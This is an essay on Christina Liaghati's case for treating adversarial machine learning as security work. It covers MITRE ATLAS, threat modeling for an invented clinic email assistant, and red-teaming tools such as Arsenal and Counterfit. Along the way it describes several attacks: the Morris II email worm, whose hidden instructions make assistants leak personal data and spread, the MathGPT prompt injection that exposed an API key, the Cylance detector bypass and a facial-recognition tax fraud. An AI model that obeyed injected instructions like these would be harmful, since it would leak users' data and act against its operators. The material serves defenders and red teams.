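# Christina Liaghati's case for treating adversarial machine learning as a security discipline

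## What Liaghati argues and the background it needs

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that make machine-learning systems err, leak data or serve an attacker, and of defenses against them. Christina Liaghati argues that handling such attacks is ordinary security work. In her view the teams that already defend an organization's networks should take on attacks on its AI as well, adapting methods they mostly know, and they should start before some major attack forces them to. ("A security discipline" is shorthand for that position rather than a quotation from her.)

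Liaghati makes her case as the leader of ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI-enabled systems. An AI-enabled system is a product or service that contains an AI model, including the surrounding software, data, interfaces and users. The catalogue belongs to MITRE, a US not-for-profit that advises the government and maintains several of the reference lists that cybersecurity staff use every day.

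Liaghati studied physics to master's level at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, then earned a doctorate in systems engineering at George Washington University, according to MITRE (2025). She worked at the defense contractor Raytheon before moving to MITRE around 2016. In 2023 she was a manager for strategy and operations at MITRE's AI and Autonomy Innovation Center and already led ATLAS. By September 2024, when she appeared on the security podcast Resilient Cyber (*S6E30*), she managed MITRE's Trustworthy and Secure AI Department, with a team of 55. She still held that post in February 2025.

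In March 2023, she and her MITRE colleague Keith Manville also began leading a one-year NATO "exploratory team" on threats to the alliance's AI-enabled systems, according to Trifiletti's *NATO Leverages MITRE’s AI Expertise*. A longer-running task group followed in May 2024.

Liaghati's most recent dated talk appears to be *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025), which she gave on September 9, 2025 at a forum on software supply chains, still under MITRE's name. No 2026 statement or newer post seems to be public. Most of the argument below comes from interviews from 2023, when chatbots were new to most people, so her remarks about what attackers do "today" need checking against later evidence.

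### Four kinds of attack

Evasion means giving a trained model an input that fools it, without changing the model. The standard example is a stop sign that somebody has altered with a sticker, so that a driverless car reads it as a speed limit. Charles Clancy, then MITRE's chief futurist, mentioned this example in an interview with MITRE.

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from or with stored data it consults later. Avendano (2023), writing for the AI security company HiddenLayer in *MITRE ATLAS*, describes a version aimed at programmers. Someone corrupts the training data of a tool that suggests code, the tool suggests malicious code, and developers unknowingly add it to their company's software.

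An attacker can steal a model without breaking in, by sending thousands of questions to a model that a company rents out and training an inexpensive imitation on the answers. A related attack extracts the model's training data. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), an article Liaghati co-wrote, cites researchers who recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for $200 in query costs.

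Prompt injection is an attack on language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, in which the attacker places instructions in the model's input to make it act against the intent of its operator or user. Liaghati's example is MathGPT, a website that answered math questions by having a language model pass them to the programming language Python for calculation. A friendly hacker asked it for a computation that never ends, and the site went down for a couple of days. The same weakness exposed the site's access key for GPT, which a criminal could have used to run up charges on the site's account. In other cases, the instructions arrive without the victim typing anything, in material that the model reads for them, such as an email.

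These categories are still changing. According to the OECD's summary, the 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for predictive models, and adds prompt injection, supply-chain attacks and the security of AI agents for models that generate text or images. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a new draft centered on attacks against agentic systems, AI that takes actions as well as producing answers. The agency is taking comments until December 18.

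### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of how attackers behave in conventional computer systems. Its two basic units are the tactic, which is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack (getting a first foothold, say, or stealing data), and the technique, which is a way of reaching that goal. The catalogue takes the form of a table: tactics run across the top, roughly in the order in which an attacker would pursue them, and techniques sit underneath. What defenders get from this is mainly a common vocabulary. Two companies can compare break-ins technique by technique, and the FBI and other US agencies use the same terms in their public advisories, as Liaghati and Baker (2024) point out in slides from a joint presentation. (Jon Baker directs MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which runs research projects with large companies.)

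In 2020 MITRE, Microsoft and eleven other organizations, including IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch and Airbus, published a table of the same kind for attacks on machine learning, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Mikel Rodriguez, who then directed MITRE's AI center, said they built it from observed attacks because analysts who try to imagine every possible weakness never make progress. Academic work then also tended to study one vulnerability at a time, whereas a real attacker strings several together.

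The matrix became ATLAS, which MITRE first released in June 2021. ATLAS kept the columns of tactics with techniques beneath them, and each of its case studies traces one attack through the table. One covers Cylance, whose software used machine learning to recognize malware. Researchers worked out how the model made its decisions, then appended strings of text from harmless files to malware the software had previously caught, and the software classified it as benign. The tactic, meaning the attacker's goal, was to get past the detector, and the technique was padding the file. ATLAS calls this case an exercise because researchers did it as a test, and reserves "incident" for real attacks.

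ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies after an update two months later.

The resemblance to ATT&CK is deliberate. In The Secure Developer's interview *The Need For Diverse Perspectives In AI Security With Dr. Christina Liaghati*, which seems to date from late 2023, she says her team wanted tools that would look familiar to security professionals, so that they could start on these threats more easily. Another reason is that an attack on an AI-enabled system usually mixes AI-specific steps with conventional ones, so a defender who can read only one of the two tables will miss part of what happened.

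### The argument, premise by premise

Liaghati makes her case in conversation, and the numbering of the premises here is a reconstruction. The fourth premise is also a reconstruction; she acts on it more than she asserts it.

1. Organizations are putting AI into consequential systems. (She states this.)
2. In doing so they are repeating the mistakes of the early internet. (She states this.)
3. Attackers are already exploiting AI-enabled systems. (She states this.)
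4. Security teams have methods that will work here, once somebody adapts them. (Reconstructed from the tools she has built and how she explains them.)
5. Organizations share the risks, so they need to share data about attacks. (She states this.)

It follows, if the premises hold, that security teams should take on attacks on AI now. The "now" is hers in so many words.

Liaghati's first premise, which sets the scope of the rest of her argument, is that AI now does high-stakes work. In DefenseScoop's *NATO taps MITRE to lead AI adoption and assurance ‘exploratory teams’*, she says AI is no longer just "movie recommenders and Snapchat filters", and she worries about its use in healthcare, transportation, critical infrastructure and government. She grants that plenty of AI does lower-stakes work, so her case for a thorough security process is much stronger for a hospital than for a photo app.

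She is most emphatic about the second premise, saying "This is literally cyber security all over again". Engineers of the early internet built systems to work and thought about attackers later, until a few famous incidents shocked them. She mentions "the worm attack on the internet", presumably the Morris worm of 1988. Rodriguez had already made the comparison in the interview about the 2020 matrix, saying that AI stood roughly where the internet had stood in the late 1980s and that it was "potentially not too late". Liaghati adds a deadline, describing a "tiny proactive window" in which organizations can still secure their systems before the equivalent shock arrives.

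The analogy supports the urgency fairly well but the remedy less well, because two generations of engineers can make the same mistake and still need different fixes.

For the third premise her usual evidence is a $77 million fraud in which two people fooled the facial recognition of a Chinese tax authority. Some of her colleagues were cooler about the danger. Clancy thought in 2020 that people often overstated the risks of AI, and that adversaries going after critical infrastructure would typically try something else first. (He cited a saying in the power industry that the electric grid's most dangerous adversaries are squirrels.)

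Later events have lent support to Liaghati's case. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), published in August 2026, describes attacks that Microsoft examined on AI systems exposed to the internet. Attackers exploited LiteLLM gateways, which pass an organization's requests to language models, then stole login credentials, secured lasting access and mined cryptocurrency. These are familiar crimes that don't require fooling a model. They confirm that attackers target AI-enabled systems, but they are much weaker evidence of how often attackers use evasion or poisoning. Liaghati would probably not object, since she said in 2023 that in many real attacks the model performs as designed and the weakness lies in how people have connected it to other systems.

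That observation is also the best argument for the fourth premise. If the weak points are mostly connections, permissions and unguarded inputs, then security staff have the right skills. Her team worked from this assumption when it added ATLAS techniques to Caldera, a program that security teams already used to replay known attacker behavior against their own systems. The aim was to let those teams test AI components without starting a separate practice.

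But she does not think the old methods are enough. They "don't mitigate these risks nearly as well as people assume", she said in 2023, and some flaws in a model can't be fixed with a patch. So "cyber security all over again" is better read as meaning that the working habits carry over (study real attackers, test your own systems, share what you find), while many of the specific fixes have to be new. MITRE's position has remained similar. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) call traditional cybersecurity models essential but say that they miss some of the attack paths that AI opens up.

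Practitioners outside MITRE divide along similar lines, though less sharply than their slogans suggest. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), a collection of abstracts from an event on AI incidents, includes one by Robert Saul, who runs customer incident response at Amazon Web Services. He holds that responding to AI incidents "is not a new discipline" but the same planning cycle with new assets and new ways to fail, though he also says that every phase of the cycle needs rethinking. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity rejects both the view that AI is just more IT and the view that defenders must start over. He keeps the standard cycle and identifies a point in each phase where it fails for AI agents. For example, defenders usually contain an incident by isolating part of a network, but with an agent they have to reduce its authority. James Perry of CrowdStrike goes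 further and says that the traditional methods were not designed for AI infrastructure, which is often short-lived and unlogged. All three are reporting professional judgment and have not tested how well the adapted methods perform.

Vectra AI, a security vendor, says about 70% of the mitigations in ATLAS correspond to existing security controls. If that is right, most of the list will look familiar to a security team. But the figure doesn't measure how many attacks those mitigations stop.

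The fifth premise rests on risks that companies share. They build on the same suppliers' models and code, and a scandal at one company damages trust in all of them. Liaghati says, "The community is only as strong as its weakest link", so she wants organizations to pool what they know about attacks, with protections for those who report. This premise could hold even if the fourth failed, because defenders who needed entirely new methods would have, if anything, more reason to share what they learn.

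### Security as one part of assurance

Liaghati and Baker separate three things that "AI and cybersecurity" can mean. Defenders can use AI to improve their own work, such as detecting intrusions. Attackers can use AI against any target, conventional or not. And AI-enabled systems have weaknesses of their own that need to be secured, which is the subject of Liaghati's argument. Using a chatbot to write more convincing scam emails is an example of the second. A scam email that hijacks the recipient's AI assistant is an example of the third, and also of the second if a chatbot wrote it.

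Liaghati treats security as one component of what she calls AI assurance, the grounds for confidence that a system is fit for its use. The slides break assurance into seven properties: secure, equitable, interpretable, robust, privacy-enhanced, safe and reliable. "Secure" means that others cannot tamper with the system, steal it or easily get around it. A hiring tool could be secure and still discriminate against applicants. This is partly why Liaghati wants psychologists and design specialists involved from the start. She does not expect AI developers to learn enough about social bias to manage without them.

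Liaghati also uses this wider frame to answer managers who fear that security will slow them down. She tells The Secure Developer that security experts want people to feel good about deploying AI, not to stop using it, and that adoption may "in some cases" go faster where an organization can show that it has dealt with the risks. In Trifiletti's article, she gives the example of a military officer who has to make a decision with AI tools they do not fully understand. The officer may well go back to older methods, leaving the system the organization bought unused.

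This is plausible, and the hedge is justified. The officer's problem is a lack of understanding, which security testing alone won't fix. Testing can also turn up a flaw serious enough to send a model back to the design stage, which delays the project even if the security work earns trust later. Liaghati gives no figures for how often each of these happens.

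## Threat modeling: deciding which attacks to prepare for

A threat model is a structured account of who might attack a system, how, and with what result. No organization can prepare for every attack in ATLAS, and Liaghati doesn't offer a single ranking for all organizations. She told The Secure Developer that the risks are "so context, and data, and mission-specific" that each organization has to learn to analyze its own.

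The steps below are a reconstruction from Liaghati's advice and from the way MITRE organizes its catalogues, since she has not set out one fixed procedure. They use an invented example, a clinic whose AI assistant reads incoming email, looks up related messages in an archive, and writes and sends replies.

### From a system to a shortlist

The team begins with what the system is for and what harm its failure would cause. For the clinic, that might mean leaked patient records, a wrong answer about medication, or a week without email. The team considers harms before attacks because the harm an attack could do determines how much effort to put into preparing for it.

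Liaghati wants people from several disciplines to take part in threat modeling. She complains that security staff are often asked to fix a system just before launch, which is too late if the model needs retraining. She also wants the team to keep looking for risks through development, deployment and maintenance. At the clinic, a nurse would know which wrong answers could hurt somebody, and a receptionist would know that nobody reads the assistant's replies on busy days, while an engineer might not think of either problem. Liaghati says that bringing in varied perspectives early is among the most effective approaches she has seen, though she concedes that nobody has a perfect model for doing this yet. This is her impression from working with many organizations, and she cites no comparison of mixed teams with ordinary ones.

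Next, the team lists the AI components and everything they connect to: the model and its supplier, the stored emails, and the account that sends replies. The connections deserve at least as much attention as the model. MathGPT, for example, went down because of its link to Python. For each component and connection, the team asks who can put something in and what the system can do with it. Anyone can put text in front of the clinic's model by emailing the clinic.

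The team then picks plausible techniques from ATLAS and ATT&CK. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST draft of November 2026 (Hamin, 2026), classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The team can use these categories to shorten a long list. For instance, a stranger with an email account can't reach the supplier's training data, but can plant a message in the clinic's store of old emails just by sending it.

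ATLAS includes a case that closely fits the clinic. Morris II, which Liaghati and Baker describe in their slides, is a worm that researchers built as a demonstration. It arrives as an email with hidden instructions. The victim's AI assistant retrieves the email as background for a reply, without the victim clicking on anything, and follows the instructions to leak personal information. It also copies the instructions into its automatic reply, which passes them to the next mailbox that has a similar assistant. The team would also add a more ordinary attack from ATT&CK, the theft of an employee's password through a fake login page, which opens the same mailbox without involving AI.

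The fourth step is to rank the attacks by strength of evidence and by consequence. Password theft belongs near the top because there is abundant evidence for it and it would expose patient records. The worm has only been demonstrated, but it also belongs near the top because it would expose the same records and spread. Copying the model through thousands of queries goes to the bottom, since the clinic rents its model and would lose little. A rough order is about as much as the evidence can support, because the probabilities needed to calculate each attack's expected damage aren't available.

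Finally, the team chooses mitigations. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, recommends assuming that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Designers should therefore limit what the model may do and where its output can go. The clinic could take away the assistant's permission to send email unsupervised and let it look up only messages from the patient it is answering. Both measures work even against instructions nobody has seen before, which a filter for suspicious phrases would not reliably catch. For the stolen password, the clinic needs an ordinary second login check.

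### The tax fraud, step by step

Liaghati's favorite case shows why the list of connections matters. Two people in China bought headshots and matching personal details on the black market. They turned the headshots into crude videos of faces blinking, opening and closing their mouths, and twisting slightly. They had also modified cheap phones to present a recorded video in place of the live camera feed. The tax authority's facial recognition accepted the videos, so the pair gained accounts in the tax system and used a shell company to send false invoices. The scheme ran for two and a half years.

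Here is one reasonable way to map the four steps in the slides, with defenses added as illustrations.

| What the pair did | Tactic | Technique | Possible defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified a cheap phone to show a false video feed | Resource development (assembling what the attack needs) | Obtain hardware and software | Reject phones that cannot prove the feed comes from their camera |
| Animated black-market headshots | Resource development | Obtain identity data and create false content | Stop treating a face and personal details as secrets |
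| Registered accounts as the people in the photos | Initial access | Evade the AI model | Request random head movements; require a second proof of identity |
| Sent false invoices from a shell company | Impact | Cause financial harm | Cap invoicing by new companies; investigate unusual volumes |

The tax authority could not see the first two steps, which took place on the fraudsters' own equipment. An ordinary fraud team could have caught the fraudsters at the last step without any knowledge of machine learning, and it had two and a half years to do so. A threat model limited to the facial recognition software would have left out that defense.

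Liaghati says both that the facial recognition didn't fail and that the videos were enough to fool it. Both can be true if the software correctly matched each face to a citizen but nothing confirmed that the citizen was in front of the camera. An assumption about the input failed, which makes this an evasion attack, though the attackers didn't need to know how the model worked inside.

Liaghati says in the interview, and again in the slides with Baker, that the two attackers stole $77 million. But they issued false invoices, and the amount written on a false invoice can be far larger than what the forger earns from it. Neither account makes clear which of these the $77 million measures. When using the case to estimate consequences, it is safer to treat the figure as the scale of the scheme than as a confirmed loss to the tax authority.

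### What attackers do and what researchers study

Attacks that use cheap phones and bought headshots are much simpler than the ones that made this field famous. For years, Liaghati says, people talked about glasses and hoodies with odd patterns that let the wearer evade a computer vision system, and about adversarial patches, printed designs that make such a system misread a scene. Researchers typically compute these patterns from the model's gradient, which measures how the model's output shifts with each small change to its input. They follow the gradient to find the small change that causes the most error. This takes expertise, and usually either access to the model's internals or a decent substitute for the model. Liaghati says attackers seldom bother, because what she calls "basic hygiene" is poor enough to exploit directly.

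The best-known study of this gap, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), supports her view. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry examined real cases, including phishing pages built to evade a machine-learning detector. The phishers used simple tricks such as cropping or blurring a company's logo. The researchers also reviewed recent papers from the leading security conferences and argued that threat models should be built around what an attack costs the attacker. It is a position paper with a handful of cases, so it supports the claim that attackers often use simple methods much better than it supports any estimate of how often they do.

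An older Microsoft survey tends to come up in the same discussions, but it measured how prepared organizations were, not what attackers were doing. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The organizations worried most about data poisoning. The survey is good evidence that organizations were unprepared in 2020, but the sample is small and dates from before chatbots were common.

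In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris go a little further than Liaghati. They point out that training a model to resist manipulated inputs is expensive and usually makes it less accurate on normal ones. They conclude that this training isn't worthwhile for many organizations, either because an attack is unlikely or because a defense outside the model, such as capping a new company's invoices, works better. They also identify some situations in which a robust model is necessary. Their conclusion fits the ranking step well but fits less well with the urgency of Liaghati's talks, since an organization that follows the steps honestly may find that some of the famous attacks need no action.

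More recent evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. The credential thefts from AI gateways that Microsoft described in August 2026 did not involve tricking a model. TECH+'s *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) reports that the Orca AI Incident Archive, an open database of security cases involving AI agents, had 354 records from December 2024 to September 22, 2026, with actual harm confirmed in 127. The cases include misused credentials and prompt injection through material that the agent reads. They also include attackers using agents as tools against other targets, so not all 354 are attacks on AI.

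Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models, as they had in the two previous editions. But Coker reports that it would not make the top ten by raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be right, but incident counts would also be low if practitioners were overestimating the threat. Practitioners' opinions and the incident record match closely for the second-ranked risk, the disclosure of sensitive information.

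Liaghati expected attacks to become more sophisticated as defenses improved, as usually happens in computer security. There are some signs of this. In 2024, hidden instructions that hijack an assistant were known from demonstrations such as Morris II, and by 2026 they appeared in incident archives. But these attacks are written in ordinary sentences, and the added sophistication is in getting them to where the assistant will read them. The records contain no sign that criminals have started using patterned glasses, and no evidence that better defenses caused the change. Companies have also given their assistants far more to read and far more permission to act, which would attract attackers regardless of the defenses.

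In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave several reasons to study stronger attacks than criminals use today. One is that some systems will face a determined adversary. Another is that the worst case is worth knowing even without an adversary, because rare accidents can produce inputs as bad as hostile ones. A defense tested only against weak attacks may also fail as soon as someone adapts to it, and a defender would rather learn that from a colleague than from an attacker. The Cylance bypass is another reason to study such attacks, since it took expertise to find but anybody could copy the finished attack.

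The mismatch is mainly a problem for whoever allocates a security budget. A hospital will prepare for the wrong attacks if it treats the research literature as a forecast, but if it reads only incident reports, it will be ready only for the kinds of attacks that have already happened.

### How much the ATLAS record can prove

ATLAS tries to help with this by labeling how strong the evidence for each technique is. MITRE ATLAS introduced the label, technique maturity, in September 2025, with three levels:

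- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in an incident.

Cunningham and Dotter explain that users can now filter the whole table by these levels to separate emerging threats from mature ones. This improves the ranking step, but a single incident is enough to make a technique "realized", the same label given to one that criminals use every week. The label also doesn't reflect how serious an attack's consequences would be. A hospital might reasonably rank a feasible attack on its drug-dosing model above a realized attack on its appointment chatbot.

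The number of case studies is uncertain, partly because ATLAS now changes every month. The total of 42 dates from November 2025, and Vectra AI mentions another release in February 2026. Cunningham and Dotter say the phase of work that ended in April 2026 added more than 20 case studies and more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Some of those were probably already in the November figures, so adding 20 to 42 would count some cases twice.

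It is harder still to tell how many of the cases are real attacks, because no published count for the latest release seems to separate incidents from exercises. Among the cases that Liaghati and Baker list as additions in 2024, for example, ShadowRay was an attack campaign by criminals and Morris II was a demonstration by researchers, but each adds one to the total. Quoting the total as the number of attacks therefore overstates how many occurred.

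Even a catalogue made up entirely of incidents could not give attack rates. Calculating a rate requires the number of AI-enabled systems exposed to an attack over some period, which ATLAS doesn't collect, and an estimate of how many attacks go unnoticed or unpublished. Suppose a catalogue holds ten cases of one technique and two of another. If victims report half of all attacks of the first kind and one in a hundred of the second, the true numbers are 20 and 200, so the technique with fewer recorded cases is ten times as common. Nobody knows what share of attacks victims actually report, but it probably differs a lot between techniques, since a crashed website is easier to notice than a copied model.

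*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its own counts, which show what people noticed and wrote up. Its database covers attacks carried out with AI, not attacks on AI. By November 17, 2026, it held 289 reports since 2023, and the yearly count had risen from 80 in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. Only 57 of the 289 reports had two or more independent publishers.

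Case studies can show that an attack is possible and how its steps fit together, and Liaghati mostly uses them this way. On Resilient Cyber, she valued them for cutting through hype, which a detailed account of one fraud does well. But her claim that attackers exploit basic lapses the most is about frequency, and the cases are suggestive evidence for that at best.

### Two catalogues that increasingly overlap

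A team that follows the steps above has to search both ATLAS and ATT&CK, and the boundary between them has been moving. In 2024 Liaghati and Baker said the aims of a joint project included aligning ATLAS with the current version of ATT&CK and making a plan that "may keep" the two aligned. They had reason to be cautious. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's tactic for evading defenses into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to its release notes for ATT&CK v19. ATLAS had adopted the old tactic from ATT&CK, so its editors must follow each such change or let the catalogues diverge.

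Meanwhile, ATT&CK has been adding material about AI. Most of the AI material in version 19 concerned attackers who use AI, for instance to research targets with public chatbots or to generate fake voices and documents. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* shows that prompt injection appeared only as an example, under a technique for hiding content in invisible characters.

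Version 20 of ATT&CK, released on October 13, 2026, went further. MITRE's release notes describe new "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" for company networks. The Japanese trade press report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) lists prompt injection and the removal of data through AI agents among the additions. The release also documents a breach of Mexican government infrastructure in which the attackers used AI but did not necessarily attack an AI system.

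ATT&CK, the catalogue that security teams already use for conventional break-ins, now covers prompt injection, so some teams will find it there without opening ATLAS. This is some of the better support for Liaghati's view that attacks on AI belong with the rest of security. But only some of the 227 techniques that ATT&CK v20 lists for company networks are about AI, and MITRE still publishes ATLAS separately, with its own techniques, cases and maturity labels. In the clinic's case, ATT&CK covers the stolen password, ATLAS covers the self-copying email, and both cover prompt injection.

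## Red teaming and the flaws that cannot simply be patched

A threat model is a set of informed guesses about how a system will fail, and those guesses need to be tested. For Liaghati, testing them has usually meant red teaming, or authorized attacks on one's own system to find its weaknesses. She told The Secure Developer that the field was still working out how organizations should start finding their systems' vulnerabilities, and that so far a fairly traditional red team "has been the necessary solution".

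This fits her view that the risks depend on the data, the setting and the job. The clinic's supplier may have tested the model thoroughly, but never saw the clinic's mailbox or the account that sends the replies. Attacking the assembled assistant is the most direct way to find out what a hostile email would do at the clinic.

### Who does the attacking

In 2023, Liaghati observed that Microsoft, Google and other technology giants had mature AI security teams, but many large companies that were only adopting AI (she mentions Walmart and Johnson & Johnson) weren't building red teams. Some looked to outside firms, including startups that were still assembling the people and tools. Others started with open-source tools to get a first picture of their risks. She gives no numbers for these observations.

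She doesn't rank the options either. An internal team knows the system and can attack it again after every change, but people who understand both security and machine learning are scarce and expensive. An outside firm has seen how other companies fail, but it needs time to learn how this one works, and then leaves. A tool costs little to run every night, but it does threat emulation, replaying known attacker behavior, so it will miss anything nobody has programmed into it. The clinic could reasonably hire a firm once before launch and run a tool after each update.

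### How Arsenal works

The tool Liaghati mentions is Arsenal, which MITRE and Microsoft released in March 2023. Its attacks come mainly from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library that IBM started and later donated to the Linux Foundation's AI arm. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, ART covers evasion, poisoning, the theft of models through queries, and attacks on the privacy of training data. Microsoft's Counterfit wraps ART and two other libraries, TextAttack and AugLy, so a tester can run attacks from all three through one command-line program. Arsenal makes Counterfit available inside Caldera, MITRE's platform for automating attacks on a network, as MITRE's *ARSENAL* explains.

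MITRE (2023) said Arsenal was meant to let security staff emulate attacks on machine learning without a deep background in it. Another reason, Clancy said, was that other automated tools were better suited to research on specific weaknesses in a model than to the threats the model would face as part of a company's network.

MITRE's *Autonomous Adversary Profiles* documents a ready-made, seven-step test called "ML Model Evader". The test runs from an agent, a small program that the tester places on a machine in the network. The agent first checks that Counterfit is installed. It then does ordinary reconnaissance, recording the machine's network addresses, listing its open ports, and scanning for other machines and the services they run. Next, it looks for TorchServe, a program that runs trained models so that other software can send them data. The agent uses TorchServe's management interface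 to find out which models exist, then matches each one to its address on the separate prediction interface. In the last step, the tester chooses a model and some images, and Counterfit attacks the model.

These attacks need no knowledge of the model's internals. Two of them, boundary and hop-skip-jump, typically start from an image the model gets wrong and gradually shift it toward the picture the tester wants misread, keeping only changes that leave the answer wrong. Another, copycat-cnn, trains an imitation on the model's answers.

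Most of this would look familiar to network testers, which is deliberate. Every Arsenal profile combines techniques from ATT&CK and ATLAS, as real attackers tend to. Arsenal is about the most concrete form of Liaghati's argument, since a security team can use it to attack a model from a platform the team may already run. But MITRE recommends trying this profile on example environments that are vulnerable by design. Testers can learn the method from a successful run, but the run isn't evidence of how often the method would work on real systems.

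### The state of the tools

Some of the tools have held up better than others. ART has held up fairly well. Pepy.tech's download statistics page, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, dates the latest version to July 2025 and shows about 27,700 downloads, including automated ones, in a month in mid-2026.

Arsenal and Counterfit look dormant. Arsenal's code last changed on August 7, 2023, five months after its launch, according to a November 2024 record at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Counterfit's code last changed on October 4, 2023, according to a March 2025 record on the same site. In November 2025, MITRE still listed only Arsenal's abilities from June 2023 and asked for a 2018 or 2020 version of the Ubuntu operating system. Both Ubuntu versions come with an older version of Python than Caldera now requires, so a team would probably have to make some repairs before using Arsenal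 with Caldera.

Caldera itself is active. MITRE (2026) is contributing it to the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects, and says it will stay involved. The project had not made a release there by June, according to the Apache Software Foundation (2026). MITRE's *Caldera* does not list Arsenal among the plugins maintained by the Caldera team.

None of Arsenal's three documented profiles is for attacking a chatbot. Someone who followed Liaghati's 2023 suggestion today would get tests suited to image classifiers and stolen model files, though their main worry is probably a language model.

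MITRE has been working on that gap in projects published under names other than Liaghati's. In *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, Sundar (2025) announced a plan to develop structured playbooks for AI red teaming. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter reported the first scenarios, which emulate prompt injection against an organization's chatbot. The code uses Ansible, a tool that sets up computers from written instructions, so that testers can swap in different models. Contributors to the program included several banks and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, which adopt AI more than they develop it. At that point MITRE still planned to release the code and build new Caldera plugins from it, so the clinic could not yet have downloaded the code.

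NIST's March 2025 taxonomy of attacks, which Hamin wrote with five co-authors, lists other free tools for language models. Garak and PyRIT help developers find such vulnerabilities, and AgentDojo measures how easily instructions hidden in retrieved data can hijack an AI agent.

### A fault in the software and a fault in the model

MathGPT, the website that a hacker brought down through its link to Python, is Liaghati's example of what an attack can teach. (The link was there because GPT-3 was poor at exact arithmetic.) AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has a copy of the ATLAS case. The hacker tried several ways of overriding the site's instructions until GPT-3 produced code that served the hacker's purposes, and the site ran it. This gave the hacker access to the server's environment variables, which are settings that a running program can look up, and to the site's GPT-3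 key. (The hacker seems to have been an outsider who reported the problem afterwards, so this wasn't red teaming in the strict sense, but a red team could have done the same.)

The teams responsible filtered certain prompts and replaced the key, and MITRE (2023) describes the vulnerabilities as mitigated. Replacing the key shut out anyone who had copied the old one. The filter is a weaker fix, because GPT-3 remains as easy to manipulate as before. A stronger fix would leave the model unchanged and run the code it writes in an isolated environment that holds no keys and stops any calculation after a few seconds. Web developers know how to build this, and a tester can check it by repeating the original attack. ATLAS classifies the case as prompt injection, and the hacker did get in through the model, but the harm came from what the surrounding software allowed the model's output to do.

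Other findings are flaws in the model itself. "You can't just patch these bugs", Liaghati says, because many models are vulnerable either fundamentally or in the setting where an organization uses them. Suppose a red team finds that the clinic's assistant gives a dangerous answer about medication when a patient phrases the question in a certain way. Developers can't fix this by correcting a line of code, because the answer comes from the same vast set of numerical weights that produces the good answers. They can retrain the model on corrected examples, but that may change other answers, and the model may still fail on a wording nobody tried.

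Liaghati says the team may need to go back to the start of the design phase and retrain the model if the organization means to keep using it in that setting, for example with health data. The clinic rents its model and probably can't retrain it, so its realistic choices are to change supplier or to stop the assistant from answering questions about medication.

Retraining may not remove the flaw either. Hamin and the other NIST authors report that developers have tried to make models "unlearn" harmful knowledge, and that attackers have recovered it. They also say that new defenses often look very strong but quickly fail against kinds of attack their designers had not foreseen. A red team that only repeats its old attacks after retraining will therefore learn little. It should also test the version that will be deployed, since compressing a model to fit a phone or a cheaper computer can make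 it easier to attack.

### What counts as a pass

Since a model rarely resists every attack, testers have to decide how much failure is acceptable. Take a purely hypothetical case. A red team sends the clinic's assistant 200 emails with hidden instructions, and the assistant obeys 3 of them. The success rate is 1.5%, or, as a supplier might prefer to put it, the assistant resists 98.5% of attacks. But an attacker can send more than one email. If every attempt had the same 1.5% chance and no attempt affected another, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

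1 − 0.985^100 ≈ 0.78, or about 78%.

A pass mark for single attempts means little unless we know how many attempts an attacker gets and how much harm one success would do. To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the red team would need around 5,800 attempts in a row without a success, which is best done with an automated tool.

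Two hundred attempts are too few to estimate the original figure precisely. Three successes are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 4.3%, so the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts could be between 27% and 99%. Limiting the attempts may be easier than improving the model. If the clinic blocked each sender after ten emails, the attacker's chance at a 1.5% rate would fall to 14%, at least until they found another address.

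This assumes that attempts are independent, which they probably aren't. Attackers learn from their failures, so the hundredth email may be much better than the first. But a hundred variations on one bad idea may all fail for the same reason. The red team's three successes may also have exploited the same weakness with different wording, in which case an attacker who knows about it needs only one attempt.

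Hamin and co-authors also give a theoretical reason for caution. They cite a finding that as long as a model has any probability of some unwanted behavior, there are prompts that can trigger it. Such prompts may still be hard to find. The researchers therefore think testing before launch is worthwhile, because it can close off many routes and make a successful attack more trouble than most attackers will take. But they suggest that organizations that trust a model in high-stakes settings may need other measures too.

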